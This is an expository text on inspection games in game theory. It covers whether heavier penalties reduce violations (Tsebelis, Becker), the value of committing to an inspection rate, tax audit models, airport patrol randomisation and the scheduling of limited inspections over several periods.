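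Whether a population would reach this steady state is less clear. Tsebelis argued that people would reach it even if they just switched to whatever had been paying better. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, studied a version in which citizens and inspectors sometimes copy a more successful member of their own group. In very large populations, the rates circle around the equilibrium without settling. When more than half of the citizens steal, checking pays, so more inspectors do it. Once more than one in five inspectors are checking (at a penalty of 25), stealing no longer pays and becomes rarer, until checking no longer pays either. Averaged over a full cycle, the rates still equal k/r and g/p, but someone who observed a city briefly could find almost any combination of crime and policing.

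Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, gave an interpretation of the mixed equilibrium in which nobody randomises and almost nobody is indifferent. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player knows. For example, one thief may need the money a little more than another, and one inspector may have a longer walk to the site.

Suppose the penalty is 25, the gain from stealing is spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5 across inspectees, and the cost of checking is spread evenly over the same range across inspectors. In equilibrium, every inspectee whose gain is above 5.03 steals, and every inspector whose cost is below 4.70 checks. Each has a definite best choice, but to an outsider, inspectees appear to steal 47% of the time and inspectors appear to check 20% of the time. If the gains and costs vary only between 4.95 and 5.05, the theft rate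 is 49.7%. Harsanyi showed that, under certain conditions, such rates approach those of the mixed equilibrium as the private differences shrink to zero.

The penalty has a small effect on theft while the differences last. With the wider range and a penalty of 6, 53% of inspectees steal instead of 47%.

A player can want to hide their plans and also have private reasons for what they do. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines the two in a model where players differ in how likely they think the opponent is to find out their strategy. An inspector who suspects that someone in his office is leaking the schedule has good reason to roll a die on the morning of each visit, while a colleague who trusts the office can simply pick a day.

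## Does a heavier penalty reduce violations in theory?

When the penalty in the theft game rises from 6 to 25, people still steal half the time. Most legislators would expect less theft, and the standard economic theory of crime also predicts less. The game and the theory give different predictions because they treat the chance of being caught differently.

### When the chance of being caught is given

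Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects it to leave him better off than using his time and money for something else. Criminals need not differ from other people in their basic motives, only in their costs and benefits. Each takes the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment as given.

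Suppose inspectors in the theft game always check half of all cases. With a penalty of 6, a thief gains 2 on average from each theft (5 − 0.5 × 6). With a penalty of 25, he loses 7.5 on average, so he stops. If people differ in what they gain from stealing, each increase in the penalty deters a few more of them.

Becker also compared a higher chance of conviction with a heavier punishment. An offender loses 10 on average whether he faces a one in five chance of losing 50 or a one in ten chance of losing 100. If he cares only about the average, the two deter him equally. If he likes risk, he minds the second less, so raising the probability of conviction deters him more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. Early statistical studies of American felonies usually found that the probability had the larger effect, and Becker inferred that offenders on the whole like risk.

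Catching people takes police and courts, whereas raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders cared only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy would therefore be a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker saw something like this in the harsh punishments and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and America. If offenders like risk, the best policy keeps the chance of conviction well above zero.

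Becker's model includes the cost of the police, but the police make no decisions in it. The government chooses the probability of conviction, and the police maintain it even if crime has become so rare that they catch hardly anyone.

### When the police respond

Tsebelis objected to this last assumption. If drivers slow down after a fine goes up, police will patrol less, so in equilibrium the heavier penalty lowers the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged.

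Tsebelis proved the same for rewards for lawful behaviour, such as welfare programmes meant to make crime less attractive. Suppose everyone who doesn't steal receives 2, whether or not an inspector comes. Stealing then gains a person only 3 more than not stealing, so with a penalty of 25 the inspection rate drops from 5/25 to 3/25. The theft rate is still one half, because the inspector's cost and reward have not changed. The result no longer holds if the reward is above 5, because then nobody would steal.

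Tsebelis accused the economic theory of crime of the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which here means treating the police as if they didn't respond to what the public does. A single driver has no influence on patrols, so he is right to treat the chance of meeting one as given. Tsebelis accepted that the public is not one unified player, but argued that the equilibrium doesn't require it to be. A legislator commits the fallacy if he works out how drivers will respond to a new fine but forgets that the police will respond to the drivers.

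The way to reduce violations is therefore to change the inspector's payoffs. In the theft game, doubling the reward for a catch from 10 to 20 halves the theft rate to one quarter. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) tested this kind of prediction in laboratory experiments. A heavy penalty is still useful because fewer inspections are needed. Tsebelis suggested that the head of an organisation might raise both penalties and rewards for this reason, and weigh this benefit against the anxiety that severe penalties cause.

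As evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support because researchers could easily miss a modest deterrent effect in such data, especially since, as Tsebelis noted, legislators tend to make penalties harsher when crime rises.

### Repeated games and several inspectees

The result assumes that one inspector and one inspectee meet once. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), a debate about whether such games are enough, William Bianco argued that the game should be repeated.

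Repeating the game can change the outcome a good deal. Suppose the worker in the employer–worker game finds out each evening whether the employer inspected that day. The employer inspects and the worker works every day, but if the employer ever skips an inspection, both switch permanently to their equilibrium rates from the single game. An employer who keeps inspecting earns 32 a day. Skipping once saves him 8, but he then earns only 16 a day, so it is worth inspecting every day if the chance of another day is at least one third. Under this arrangement the worker never shirks, compared with 40% of the time in the single game.

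This doesn't restore Becker's prediction. Once the penalty is large enough that a worker who expects an inspection will work, shirking is zero, so a heavier penalty has no further effect. The players could also still repeat the original equilibrium every day. The arrangement works only because the employer loses when the worker shirks. The inspector in the theft game loses nothing from thefts he doesn't catch, so he has no reason to pay 5 a day to prevent them.

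In another article with the main title *Crime and Punishment*, Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom (1991) studied games with more players. They found that Tsebelis's claim holds only in some cases, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position.

Suppose one visit covers two neighbours. It still costs the inspector 5 and earns him 10 for each thief he finds, and the penalty for each neighbour is 25. The inspector is indifferent when he expects to find half a thief per visit, so in one equilibrium each neighbour steals a quarter of the time and the inspector visits 20% of the time. If the penalty for the first neighbour alone rises to 50, he would lose 5 on average by stealing at the old inspection rate, so he stops. The second neighbour then steals half the time. The heavier penalty deters the neighbour who faces it, but total theft stays the same.

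### Offences that come in degrees

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen rejected the claim that heavier penalties don't reduce violations. The claim fails if the police can choose their inspection rate first and stick to it, which gives Becker's assumption a basis in game theory. If both sides choose at once, the claim holds only for small changes in payoffs and only when the choices are distinct options, such as stealing or not stealing.

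Drivers choose how far to exceed the speed limit. Suppose a driver would go 10 km/h over the limit without police, and slows down by 1 km/h for each unit of fine he expects to pay per km/h of excess. The police patrol more when people drive faster, on a third of days if drivers are 6.7 km/h over the limit and on a quarter of days if they are 5 km/h over. With a fine of 10 per km/h, the two sides settle at 6.7 km/h over the limit and patrols on a third of days. If the fine doubles, they settle at 5 km/h over and patrols on a quarter of days. The police patrol less, as Tsebelis predicted, but drivers also slow down.

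The difference is that the driver can always go slightly slower, so he need not be indifferent between two extremes. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen compared this to buying apples. If a shop sells apples only in lots of fifty, a customer may still buy none after the price falls, but he might buy two or three if the shop sold them singly.

Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in the penalty had no effect. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, worked out how far each side was right when offences come in several distinct sizes. In an example with the same structure, a factory can install a full filter for 10, half a filter for 4 or no filter. An inspection costs the agency 5. Catching a factory without a filter is worth 10 to the agency, but catching one with half a filter is worth only 2. The fine for half a filter stays at 15, and only the fine for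 no filter changes.

| Fine for no filter | Full filter | Half filter | No filter | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 42% |
| 40 | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 16% |

A fine of 8 is cheaper than a full filter, so every factory goes without one and pays the fine. Raising the fine to 20 halves the number of factories without a filter. Between 20 and 24, a higher fine lowers the inspection rate but doesn't change how factories behave, as Tsebelis predicted. At 40, inspections are so rare that half a filter has a lower expected cost than a full one. The share of factories with no filter falls to 37.5%, but no factory installs a full filter any more, and average spending on filters drops from 5 to 2.5.

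According to Franckx, the penalties determine which options people choose between, and the inspector's costs and benefits determine how often they choose each one. Small changes in the penalty therefore affect only the inspection rate, while large ones can change people's behaviour, and not always for the better. Similarly, in the theft game, raising the penalty from 4 to 6, above the gain of 5, cuts theft from 100% to 50%, but raising it from 6 to 25 does not reduce theft further.

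### Who gets the fine and who pays the bonus

A penalty reduces violations if it also makes catching a violator more valuable to the inspector, as with the fares in Munich. In the employer–worker game, the inspection cost h is 8 and the wage w is 20, and the worker shirks at the rate h/w. If a worker caught shirking must also pay the employer a fine f, catching a shirker is worth w + f to the employer, and the shirking rate falls to h/(w + f).

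A bonus for good work has the opposite effect if the employer pays it. Suppose he pays b to any worker he inspects and finds working. Inspecting an honest worker then costs him more, so he must think shirking is more likely before he will inspect, and the shirking rate rises to (h + b)/(w + b).

The table shows a fine of 12 and a bonus of 4. The last column gives the daily loss compared with the best outcome, in which the worker works and nobody inspects. Fines and bonuses don't count as losses because one party gains what another pays.

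| | Shirking rate | Inspection rate | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine or bonus | 0.40 | 0.75 | 24.0 |
| Fine paid to the employer | 0.25 | 0.47 | 15.0 |
| Fine paid to the state | 0.40 | 0.47 | 21.8 |
| Bonus paid by the employer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 27.5 |
| Bonus paid by the state | 0.40 | 0.63 | 23.0 |

Tsebelis's theorems describe the two rows in which the state receives the fine or pays the bonus. The inspector's payoffs don't change in those rows, so the shirking rate doesn't change either.

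Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, use a general model in which the inspector keeps the fine and loses an amount equal to the offender's profit whenever a violation succeeds. If inspections always detect violations, the violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the sum of the profit and the fine. When the cost and the profit are both 5, raising the fine from 15 to 45 lowers the violation rate from 25% to 10%.

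Kolokoltsov and colleagues also report that Pradiptyo rebuilt Tsebelis's game using mostly British evidence and concluded that paying people without criminal records could, in theory, reduce offending, while harsher punishment would reduce only enforcement. In a game of this kind, the payments can reduce offending only if they change what the authority gains from enforcing the law or make crime unattractive even when nobody is checking.

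### Can rewarding the police increase crime?

In 2004 the economist Luciano Andreozzi showed that raising police bonuses can increase crime if the police commit to an inspection rate before the public acts. Police who commit first know that their patrols affect how much crime there is, and a larger reward for each arrest gives them less reason to prevent crime.

In the theft game, suppose the penalty is 25 and the inspector dislikes theft, losing 3 from each one whether or not he catches it. If he commits to checking slightly more than 20% of cases, nobody steals, and he pays about 1 per case for inspections. If he commits to slightly less than 20%, everybody steals. With a reward of 10, he then earns about 2 per case in rewards, pays 1 for inspections and loses 3 to theft, a total of −2, so he prefers to deter theft. With a reward of 20, he earns about 4 and his total is 0, so he prefers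 to let everybody steal.

The jump from no theft to universal theft occurs because all the thieves are alike. If their gains are spread evenly between 0 and 10, doubling the reward lowers the inspection rate the inspector chooses from 25% to 22.5%, and theft rises from 37.5% to about 44%. This happens only if each theft costs the inspector more than 2. If it costs him less, a larger reward makes him inspect more, and theft falls. The effect of police bonuses here therefore depends on how much the police care about crime itself, whereas in the simultaneous game a larger reward always reduces theft.

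In the model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), theft is lowest when rewards for police are balanced with penalties for bad policing. Raising penalties for wrongful arrest beyond that point protects innocent people but allows more crime. If the penalties are too light, police investigate carelessly, which weakens deterrence because honest people are then more likely to be punished. Where police face little accountability, increasing it can therefore reduce both crime and wrongful convictions.

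### Cycles and chance

A heavier penalty also leaves the average theft rate unchanged when people in very large populations copy whoever is doing better and the rates circle around the equilibrium instead of settling there. But Ishikawa and Fontanari found that a heavier penalty can make the swings much wider. In one of their examples, a very heavy penalty produces cycles in which nearly everybody steals at the peak and hardly anybody steals at the low point.

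In a finite population, a swing of this kind can end the cycle. If only three thieves are left and all three happen to meet an inspector, they may all copy honest neighbours, leaving no thieves for others to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with half the citizens stealing and half the inspectors inspecting at the start. They ran each setting 100,000 times and recorded how often crime died out.

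Theft nearly always died out when the penalty was very heavy, and also when it was barely larger than the gain from stealing. Theft was most likely to take over at penalties in between. With a heavy penalty, the cycle passes close to the point where there are no thieves, and chance eliminates the few that remain. With a light penalty, it passes close to the point where every inspector checks. Once the last inspector who stays at home switches to checking, the others have no one to copy who stays at home, so they all keep checking. Every thief is then caught and loses slightly by stealing, so theft slowly disappears.

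In this model, the effect of the penalty disappears when there are very few inspectors per citizen. The inspectors then settle on one behaviour long before the theft rate changes much, so the outcome depends on whether the initial theft rate exceeds k/r, the rate above which inspectors gain from checking. If it does, all the inspectors soon check and crime dies out. If it is below k/r, they all stop checking and everybody ends up stealing.

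Ishikawa and Fontanari present their results as resolving the paradox that penalties don't matter, but the results depend partly on a questionable assumption about how quickly people copy each other. In their model, the probability that someone copies a more successful person is the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest difference possible in the game. A very heavy penalty for thieves raises that largest difference, so it also makes inspectors slower to copy one another, and Ishikawa and Fontanari attribute the success of heavy penalties partly to this delay. It is hard to see why a longer prison sentence for burglars would make police officers slower to copy one another.

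The more important feature is pure imitation. Nobody in the model tries anything he has not seen someone else do, so a behaviour that disappears cannot return. In a finite population, chance will eventually eliminate one of the two behaviours in each group whatever the penalty, so the penalty can influence only which one survives.

Real people can think of stealing without seeing someone else do it. Suppose crime has died out. If the inspectors have all stopped checking, the first person to steal gains 5, and his neighbours start to copy him. If the inspectors are all still checking, the first thief is caught and nobody copies him. But an inspector who stops checking saves the cost of it, his colleagues copy him, and theft becomes profitable again. Crime therefore returns in both cases.

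Kolokoltsov and colleagues study an inspector who considers how present enforcement will affect future crime. Such an inspector has a reason to keep checking even when theft is rare, because he knows it will return if he stops.

The penalty could still matter if people occasionally experimented with other strategies, because it might affect how long a population stays honest before crime returns. Testing this would require a model that specifies how often citizens and inspectors experiment.

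## What does an inspector gain by committing to an inspection rate?

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen objected to Tsebelis that the police might choose an inspection rate first and stick to it. Maschler had already studied such an inspector in 1966. The inspector announces how often he will check before the inspectee decides what to do. Game theorists call this *inspector leadership*. More generally, a game in which one player commits first is a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who recast a model of competing producers this way. The inspector reveals only the rate, so a worker may know that his employer inspects on three days out of four but not whether today is one of them.

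### The same inspections, but no shirking

In the employer–worker game, the worker works whenever the inspection rate y is above 15/20, or 0.75. The employer then earns 40 − 8y a day, which is almost 34 if he commits to a rate just over 0.75. If he commits to a rate below 0.75, the worker shirks every day and the employer loses at least 11 a day.

Without commitment, the employer inspects at practically the same rate but earns only 16 on average, because the worker shirks 40% of the time. The employer earns 34 when the worker works and −11 when he shirks. An employer who has committed to a rate inspects even if he expects to catch no one, so the shirking can disappear.

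The worker gets about 5 either way, so the whole gain goes to the employer. Together they lose 6 a day compared with the best outcome, instead of 24.

A fine for shirking, on top of the lost wage, makes commitment cheaper by lowering the required inspection rate. With a fine of 20, a shirker who is caught loses 40, and the rate falls to 15/40. The last column of the table assumes that the employer keeps the fine. If the state received it, every entry in that column would be 16.

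| Fine | Inspection rate needed | Employer's payoff with commitment | Employer's payoff without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 34 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.375 | 37 | 28 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 38 | 32 |
| 130 | 0.10 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

With commitment, nobody ever pays the fine, so it makes no difference who receives it. The heavier penalty reduces inspections without increasing shirking, as Becker's argument for heavy penalties and few checks requires. *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986) repeats a joke that this reasoning leads to a policy of "hanging with probability zero". The savings soon become small, however. The first 20 of the fine saves the employer 3 a day, and the next 20 saves only 1.

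### What happens exactly at the threshold

At an inspection rate of exactly 0.75, the worker earns 5 whether he works or shirks, so his payoffs don't determine which he does. If he would shirk, the employer would want a rate above 0.75. But the employer could always save a little by moving closer to 0.75, so no such rate would be best, and the game would have no equilibrium.

Theorists therefore assume that an indifferent inspectee complies. Maschler assumed that an inspectee with two equally good actions would choose the one better for the inspector. Von Stengel explains that this requires no goodwill. The inspector can raise the rate slightly above the threshold and get almost the same payoff as if the inspectee complied at the threshold, so compliance is the only response to the threshold rate that fits an equilibrium.

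An actual employer should set the rate a little above 0.75, because he won't know exactly how much the worker dislikes the work. A rate of 0.76 costs him only 0.08 a day more than 0.75, while a rate of 0.74 costs him about 45 a day because the worker stops working.

### When the inspector prefers violations

The inspector in the theft game loses nothing from thefts he misses, and he breaks even without commitment. With a penalty of 25, he can deter everybody by committing to check slightly more than 20% of cases, but he then spends about 1 per case on checks and catches nobody. If he commits to slightly less than 20%, everybody steals and he earns about 1 per case. He would therefore commit to the lower rate, which raises the theft rate from 50% to 100%.

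Von Stengel's general condition is that, at the threshold rate, the inspector must prefer compliance to violation. Suppose each theft costs the inspector an amount h, whether or not he catches the thief. Just above and just below the threshold he pays for practically the same number of checks. Below it he also suffers h per case, but he collects the reward r in a share g/p of cases. He therefore prefers to deter theft if

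h > r × g/p.

The inspector prefers to deter theft if h is above 2 when the penalty is 25, or above 8.3 when the penalty is 6. A heavier penalty makes deterrence more attractive because he gives up fewer catches by deterring theft. An inspector who cared about the victims' loss of 10 as if it were his own would deter theft at either penalty. A larger reward makes deterrence less attractive, which is why bonuses for the police can backfire, as Andreozzi showed in *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (2004).

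### Why an announcement is not enough

The employer's payoff of 34 depends on a promise that he would like to break, since once the worker works every day, he could save 6 a day by not inspecting. A worker who foresees this will not believe the announcement, and the two will play the original game again. Graetz and colleagues call such announcements "empty threats".

A commitment to an inspection rate is harder to keep when it works. If the inspectors deter everybody, they collect no fines, and a treasurer who compared the fines with the cost of the inspectors, as Munich's did, would be tempted to dismiss them.

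A law or treaty can take away the inspector's choice of whether to inspect. Von Stengel describes an inspector who decides in each period by using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds both sides can verify. He suggests that a treaty could specify both an overall inspection frequency and a public device of this kind. A fixed number of visits gives weaker protection, because an inspectee who has counted the last visit can violate safely. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that an inspector tells the inspectee the safeguards procedures in advance. The inspectee then complies under reasonable assumptions.

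Someone still has to check that the inspector follows the wheel. A worker who can only count visits needs a long record to do this. An inspector who visits on 75% of days will make six or fewer visits in ten days about 22% of the time, so six visits prove little. But the chance of 60 or fewer visits in 100 days is less than one in a thousand.

Delegation is another solution. Suppose the employer hires a supervisor to inspect on randomly chosen days, at a rate of three in four, and pays him 9 for each visit. The supervisor values the time and trouble of a visit at 8, so he continues to inspect even if he never finds anyone shirking. The employer earns about 33, still twice what he earned without commitment. He should not pay the supervisor for each shirker caught, since that would give the supervisor the same interests as the inspector in the theft game. The worker also has to know about the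 contract, and the employer must not be able to cancel it quietly.

Finally, an inspector who stays in the job for a long time may not need to commit to a rate. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one such inspector facing a population of potential criminals who do not think ahead. If the inspector is forward-looking, he earns as much as he would by committing to a rate. An official who expects to move on within a year has much less reason to keep checking when crime is low. An inspector's reputation also depends on people finding out roughly how often he checks, and those who cannot see this must guess, perhaps from the size of the penalty.

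### Tax audits with and without commitment

In *Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework*, Reinganum and Wilde (1985) studied a tax authority that announces its audit policy before people file their returns. They compared random audits with a *cutoff rule*, under which the authority audits everyone who reports less than a certain income and nobody else. The cutoff rule never does worse than random auditing. If taxes and fines are lump sums that do not vary with income, it is also the cheapest way to make people report truthfully.

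The rule has the odd consequence that the authority audits only people who have no reason to lie, as *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article about this research, points out. Suppose the cutoff is 50,000 and the tax rises with income. Someone who earns 80,000 can safely report 50,000, while someone who earns 30,000 would certainly be audited and so tells the truth. The authority must still carry out these audits, which raise no money, to keep richer people from reporting even less.

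Caltech also describes a more efficient scheme by Kim Border and Joel Sobel, in which the chance of an audit falls as reported income rises and some people receive a rebate if an audit finds that they told the truth. Border did not expect it to become law. He doubted that it was fair to pay only some honest taxpayers, chosen at random, or that lawmakers would reward people for doing their duty.

Graetz and colleagues dropped the assumption of commitment because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can decide whom to audit after it has seen the returns. In their model, taxpayers have either a high or a low income, and the IRS maximises revenue minus audit costs. Suppose half of taxpayers have a high income and owe 30, while the others owe 10. An audit costs 8, and a high earner caught reporting a low income pays the full 30 plus a fine of 20.

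If taxpayers are risk-neutral, a high earner has no reason to prefer honest reporting or underreporting when the IRS audits half of the low reports, because underreporting is then equally likely to save or cost 20. The IRS is indifferent about auditing a low report when one in five is false, since catching a false report is worth 40 to it and an audit costs 8. The table compares this equilibrium with what the IRS could achieve by committing to audit just over half of the low reports.

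| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers who underreport | 12.5% | 0% |
| Taxpayers audited | 31% | 25% |
| Revenue per taxpayer after audit costs | 17.5 | 18 |

Commitment eliminates evasion with fewer audits, although the gain in revenue is small. But once the honest returns are in, the IRS could raise its revenue from 18 to 20 per taxpayer by cancelling the audits, so Graetz and colleagues think taxpayers would not believe its announced audit rate.

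In their model without commitment, evasion can stay the same even when many taxpayers are always honest. Suppose half of all taxpayers, whatever their income, always tell the truth. The remaining high earners then underreport twice as often, so the total is still 12.5%. Louis Wilde, one of the researchers, concluded that television advertisements urging people to be good citizens might be misguided. The result holds only while enough people are willing to cheat. If fewer than a quarter were, in this example, auditing would never be worth its cost, and evasion would depend on how many people were willing to cheat.

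The model also predicts that a higher tax on high earners reduces evasion. The higher tax increases both the reward for underreporting and the return on an audit, but the second effect is larger. Wilde pointed out that evasion of capital gains tax was common in the United States although the rate was low, but admitted that this was not hard evidence, since capital gains are also easy to hide.

A heavier fine also reduces evasion, as with fares in Munich, because the IRS collects the fine. Graetz and colleagues show that this result depends on the IRS's assumed goal. If the IRS cared only about how much hidden income its audits uncovered, a heavier fine would change the audit rate but not the evasion rate, as Tsebelis argued.

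A promise to audit half of the low reports is credible only if the IRS could still keep it when every high earner cheats. Suppose half of taxpayers have low incomes and the IRS can afford to audit 30% of all taxpayers. If everyone is honest, that is enough to audit half of the low reports. But if all the high earners report a low income, every report is low and the IRS can audit only 30% of them, so cheating pays. Graetz and colleagues found that without commitment, too small a budget generally leads every high earner who is willing to cheat to do so, but they attribute this largely to the assumption that there are only two income levels. When people can choose how much to hide, a tight budget increases evasion more gradually.

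According to Caltech, the IRS came closest to commitment by having a computer compare tax returns with the forms that employers submitted. Everyone knew that reporting less than the wage on the form would lead to an audit, so there was no point in trying. For other returns, the IRS used a secret formula based on about 50,000 random audits that it conducted every two or three years. Wilde thought that requiring more reports from third parties would work better than fine-tuning audits, because it would leave many people with no opportunity to cheat.

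### Security patrols

Airport patrols have a similar structure, with an attacker in place of the inspectee. The police act as the leader because an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing a target.

Suppose the police have one dog team to guard two terminals, and an attack always fails where the team is present. A successful attack causes the police a loss of 6 at the larger terminal or 3 at the smaller one, and the attacker gains the same amount. If the team spends two thirds of its time at the larger terminal, the expected loss is 2 wherever the attacker strikes. If it divides its time equally, the attacker chooses the larger terminal and the expected loss is 3. It is also 3 if the team never leaves the larger terminal, because the attacker goes to the other one.

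In this example, one side's loss is the other's gain, so the police do no better by committing than they would if the attacker didn't know their plans. But they lose nothing if he learns how often they visit each terminal, as long as he cannot predict the next visit.

In 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues at the University of Southern California had developed it to solve a larger game of this kind, with several possible types of attacker. In the designers' tests, ARMOR's schedules did better than ones that treated all targets alike, but they measured this by the expected payoffs in their own model. The tests therefore confirm that the program solves the game well, but not that it prevents attacks. Attacks at any one airport are too rare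 for a before-and-after comparison to reveal much.

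## How should a few inspections be spread over many periods?

An airport's dog team can patrol tomorrow whether or not it patrolled today, but a treaty inspector may have only three visits for a whole year, so each visit leaves him fewer for later. In Dresher's 1962 model, there are n periods, such as the months of a year, and the inspector can visit in only m of them. In each period the inspectee either complies or commits the one violation he has in mind, without knowing whether the inspector is coming. The inspectee learns of each visit afterwards, so he knows how many remain. The inspector catches him only if the visit and the violation fall in the same period, and the game then ends.

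### Working back from the last period

Suppose the inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the inspectee complies throughout. The inspectee's score is the negative of the inspector's.

If the inspector has a visit left for every remaining period, the inspectee complies and the score is 0. If the inspector has none left, the inspectee violates without being caught and the score is −1. Any other position is a game in which each side has two choices, and we can solve it once we know the values of the positions one period later.

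With two periods and one visit, the inspector's scores in the first period are as follows.

| | Inspectee complies now | Inspectee violates now |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits now | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left cell is −1 because the inspector has no visit left for the second period. If he visits in the first period with probability y, his expected score is −y if the inspectee complies in that period and y − (1 − y) = 2y − 1 if the inspectee violates. The two scores are equal at y = 1/3, where both are −1/3.

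With three periods and one visit, only the bottom left cell changes. If the inspector waits and the inspectee complies, they then play the two-period game just solved, so the 0 becomes −1/3. The expected score is now −y − (1 − y)/3 if the inspectee complies and 2y − 1 if not. These are equal at y = 1/4, where both are −1/2. The inspector therefore visits in the first period with probability 1/4. If he hasn't, he visits in the second with probability 1/3, and if he still hasn't, he visits in the third for certain.

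The rate rises because the inspectee gains less by waiting as the periods run out. At the start, an inspectee who complies can hope that the inspector will use up his visit early. With two periods left, there is only one more chance of that, so violating at once becomes relatively more tempting, and the inspector has to visit with a higher probability to offset it.

Over the whole game, the visit falls in the first, second and third periods with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The last period gets twice the probability of the others because the inspectee loses less if the visit falls there. If the inspector catches him in an earlier period, he loses 1 instead of gaining 1. If he reaches the last period without having seen a visit, he knows that one is coming, so he complies and gets 0 instead of 1. Choosing each period with probability 1/3 would be worse for the inspector. The inspectee could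 wait for the last period, find two times out of three that the visit had already taken place, and expect 2/3 instead of 1/2.

### The general schedule

von Stengel solved the game for any number of periods, visits and intended violations. Suppose that a caught violator loses b times what he would have gained, so that b is 1 in the examples above. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things out of n, and let

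S(n, m) = b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + C(n, 2) × b^(m−2) + … + C(n, m).

With n periods and m visits left, the inspector visits now with probability

y = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m).

As in Pascal's triangle, each S is the sum of two others, S(n − 1, m − 1), which applies after a visit, and S(n − 1, m), which applies after a period without one. The inspector visits with probability S(n − 1, m − 1)/S(n, m). With four periods, two visits and b = 1, S is 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, the sum of 4 and 7, so he visits with probability 4/11. The probability of a visit in the next period falls to 1/4 if he does and rises to 3/7 if he doesn't.

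An inspectee who plans a single violation can expect to gain C(n − 1, m)/S(n, m). The table applies this to a year of 12 months, again with b = 1. The last column gives his gain if he cannot see the visits, for example because the inspector uses hidden instruments.

| Visits in the year | Chance of a visit in the first month | Inspectee's expected gain | Gain if visits are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
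| 1 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 49% | 0.01 | 0 |

An inspector with nine visits for twelve months starts by visiting only about half the time, although he has enough visits for three months in four. Half is enough because a violator who gains 1 if he isn't inspected and loses 1 if he is then gains nothing on average. The inspector saves the remaining visits for the end of the year, when running out would be most dangerous.

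Avenhaus and Krieger prove that the inspectee always benefits from seeing the visits. In the table, the advantage is small when visits are scarce, because counting them reveals little. It is largest with six visits, which would remove the whole gain if hidden.

### Violations the inspector never sees

Working backwards from the last period assumes that both sides know the state of the game after every period. But the inspector learns nothing about periods he doesn't inspect, so if the inspectee plans several violations, the inspector can't tell how many are still to come.

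Von Stengel's main finding is that the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the inspectee intends, because that number does not appear in the formula for y. Suppose there are three periods and one visit, each successful violation gains the inspectee 1, and he keeps his earlier gains even if caught later.

| | One intended violation | Up to two intended violations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visit in the first period | 1/4 | 1/4 |
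| Chance of a violation in the first period | 1/4 | 5/12 |
| Inspectee's expected gain | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The inspectee behaves differently and gains more, but the inspector's best schedule is the same. After a first period without a visit, the inspector visits with probability 1/3 whether or not he has just missed a violation. If the inspectee has already committed all the violations he planned, the timing of a visit makes no difference, so the inspector loses nothing by acting as though a violation were still to come.

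Dresher had solved the two extreme cases, one violation and as many as possible, but calculated only the value of each game. Von Stengel thinks Dresher would probably have noticed the common schedule if he had also calculated the inspection rates. Von Stengel looked for an intuitive reason for the result but found no better explanation than the algebra.

The result requires the penalty to be proportional to what the inspectee would have gained from that violation. Suppose a state plans two thefts of nuclear material. The first is worth 1, and the second is worth 4 because it completes the amount needed for a bomb. If the penalty for either is 1, then after a first period without a visit the inspector should visit with probability 4/9 if a theft has occurred and 1/3 if it has not. But he doesn't know whether one has occurred. If the penalty for the second theft is 4, the right rate is 1/3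 in both cases. Von Stengel proved that no other kind of penalty makes the schedule independent of past violations. A fine based on the amount stolen would meet this condition, but sanctions against a state that diverts nuclear material may be much the same for the first batch as for the last.

### What commitment can and cannot do

Commitment can eliminate violations in a single encounter, but von Stengel shows that with a fixed number of visits it prevents them only until the visits run out. The inspector commits to the schedule he would have used anyway. The inspectee complies until the last visit is over, then violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations he intended.

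Suppose there are three periods, one inspection and one intended violation, and that the inspector loses 0.5 even when it catches the violation, because the treaty has failed to prevent it.

| | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectee violates | 90% | 50% |
| Inspector catches him | 20% | 0% |
| Inspector's payoff | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Inspectee's payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 50% in the last column is the chance that the visit falls in one of the first two periods, after which the inspectee is free to violate. As in the employer–worker game, only the inspector benefits from commitment.

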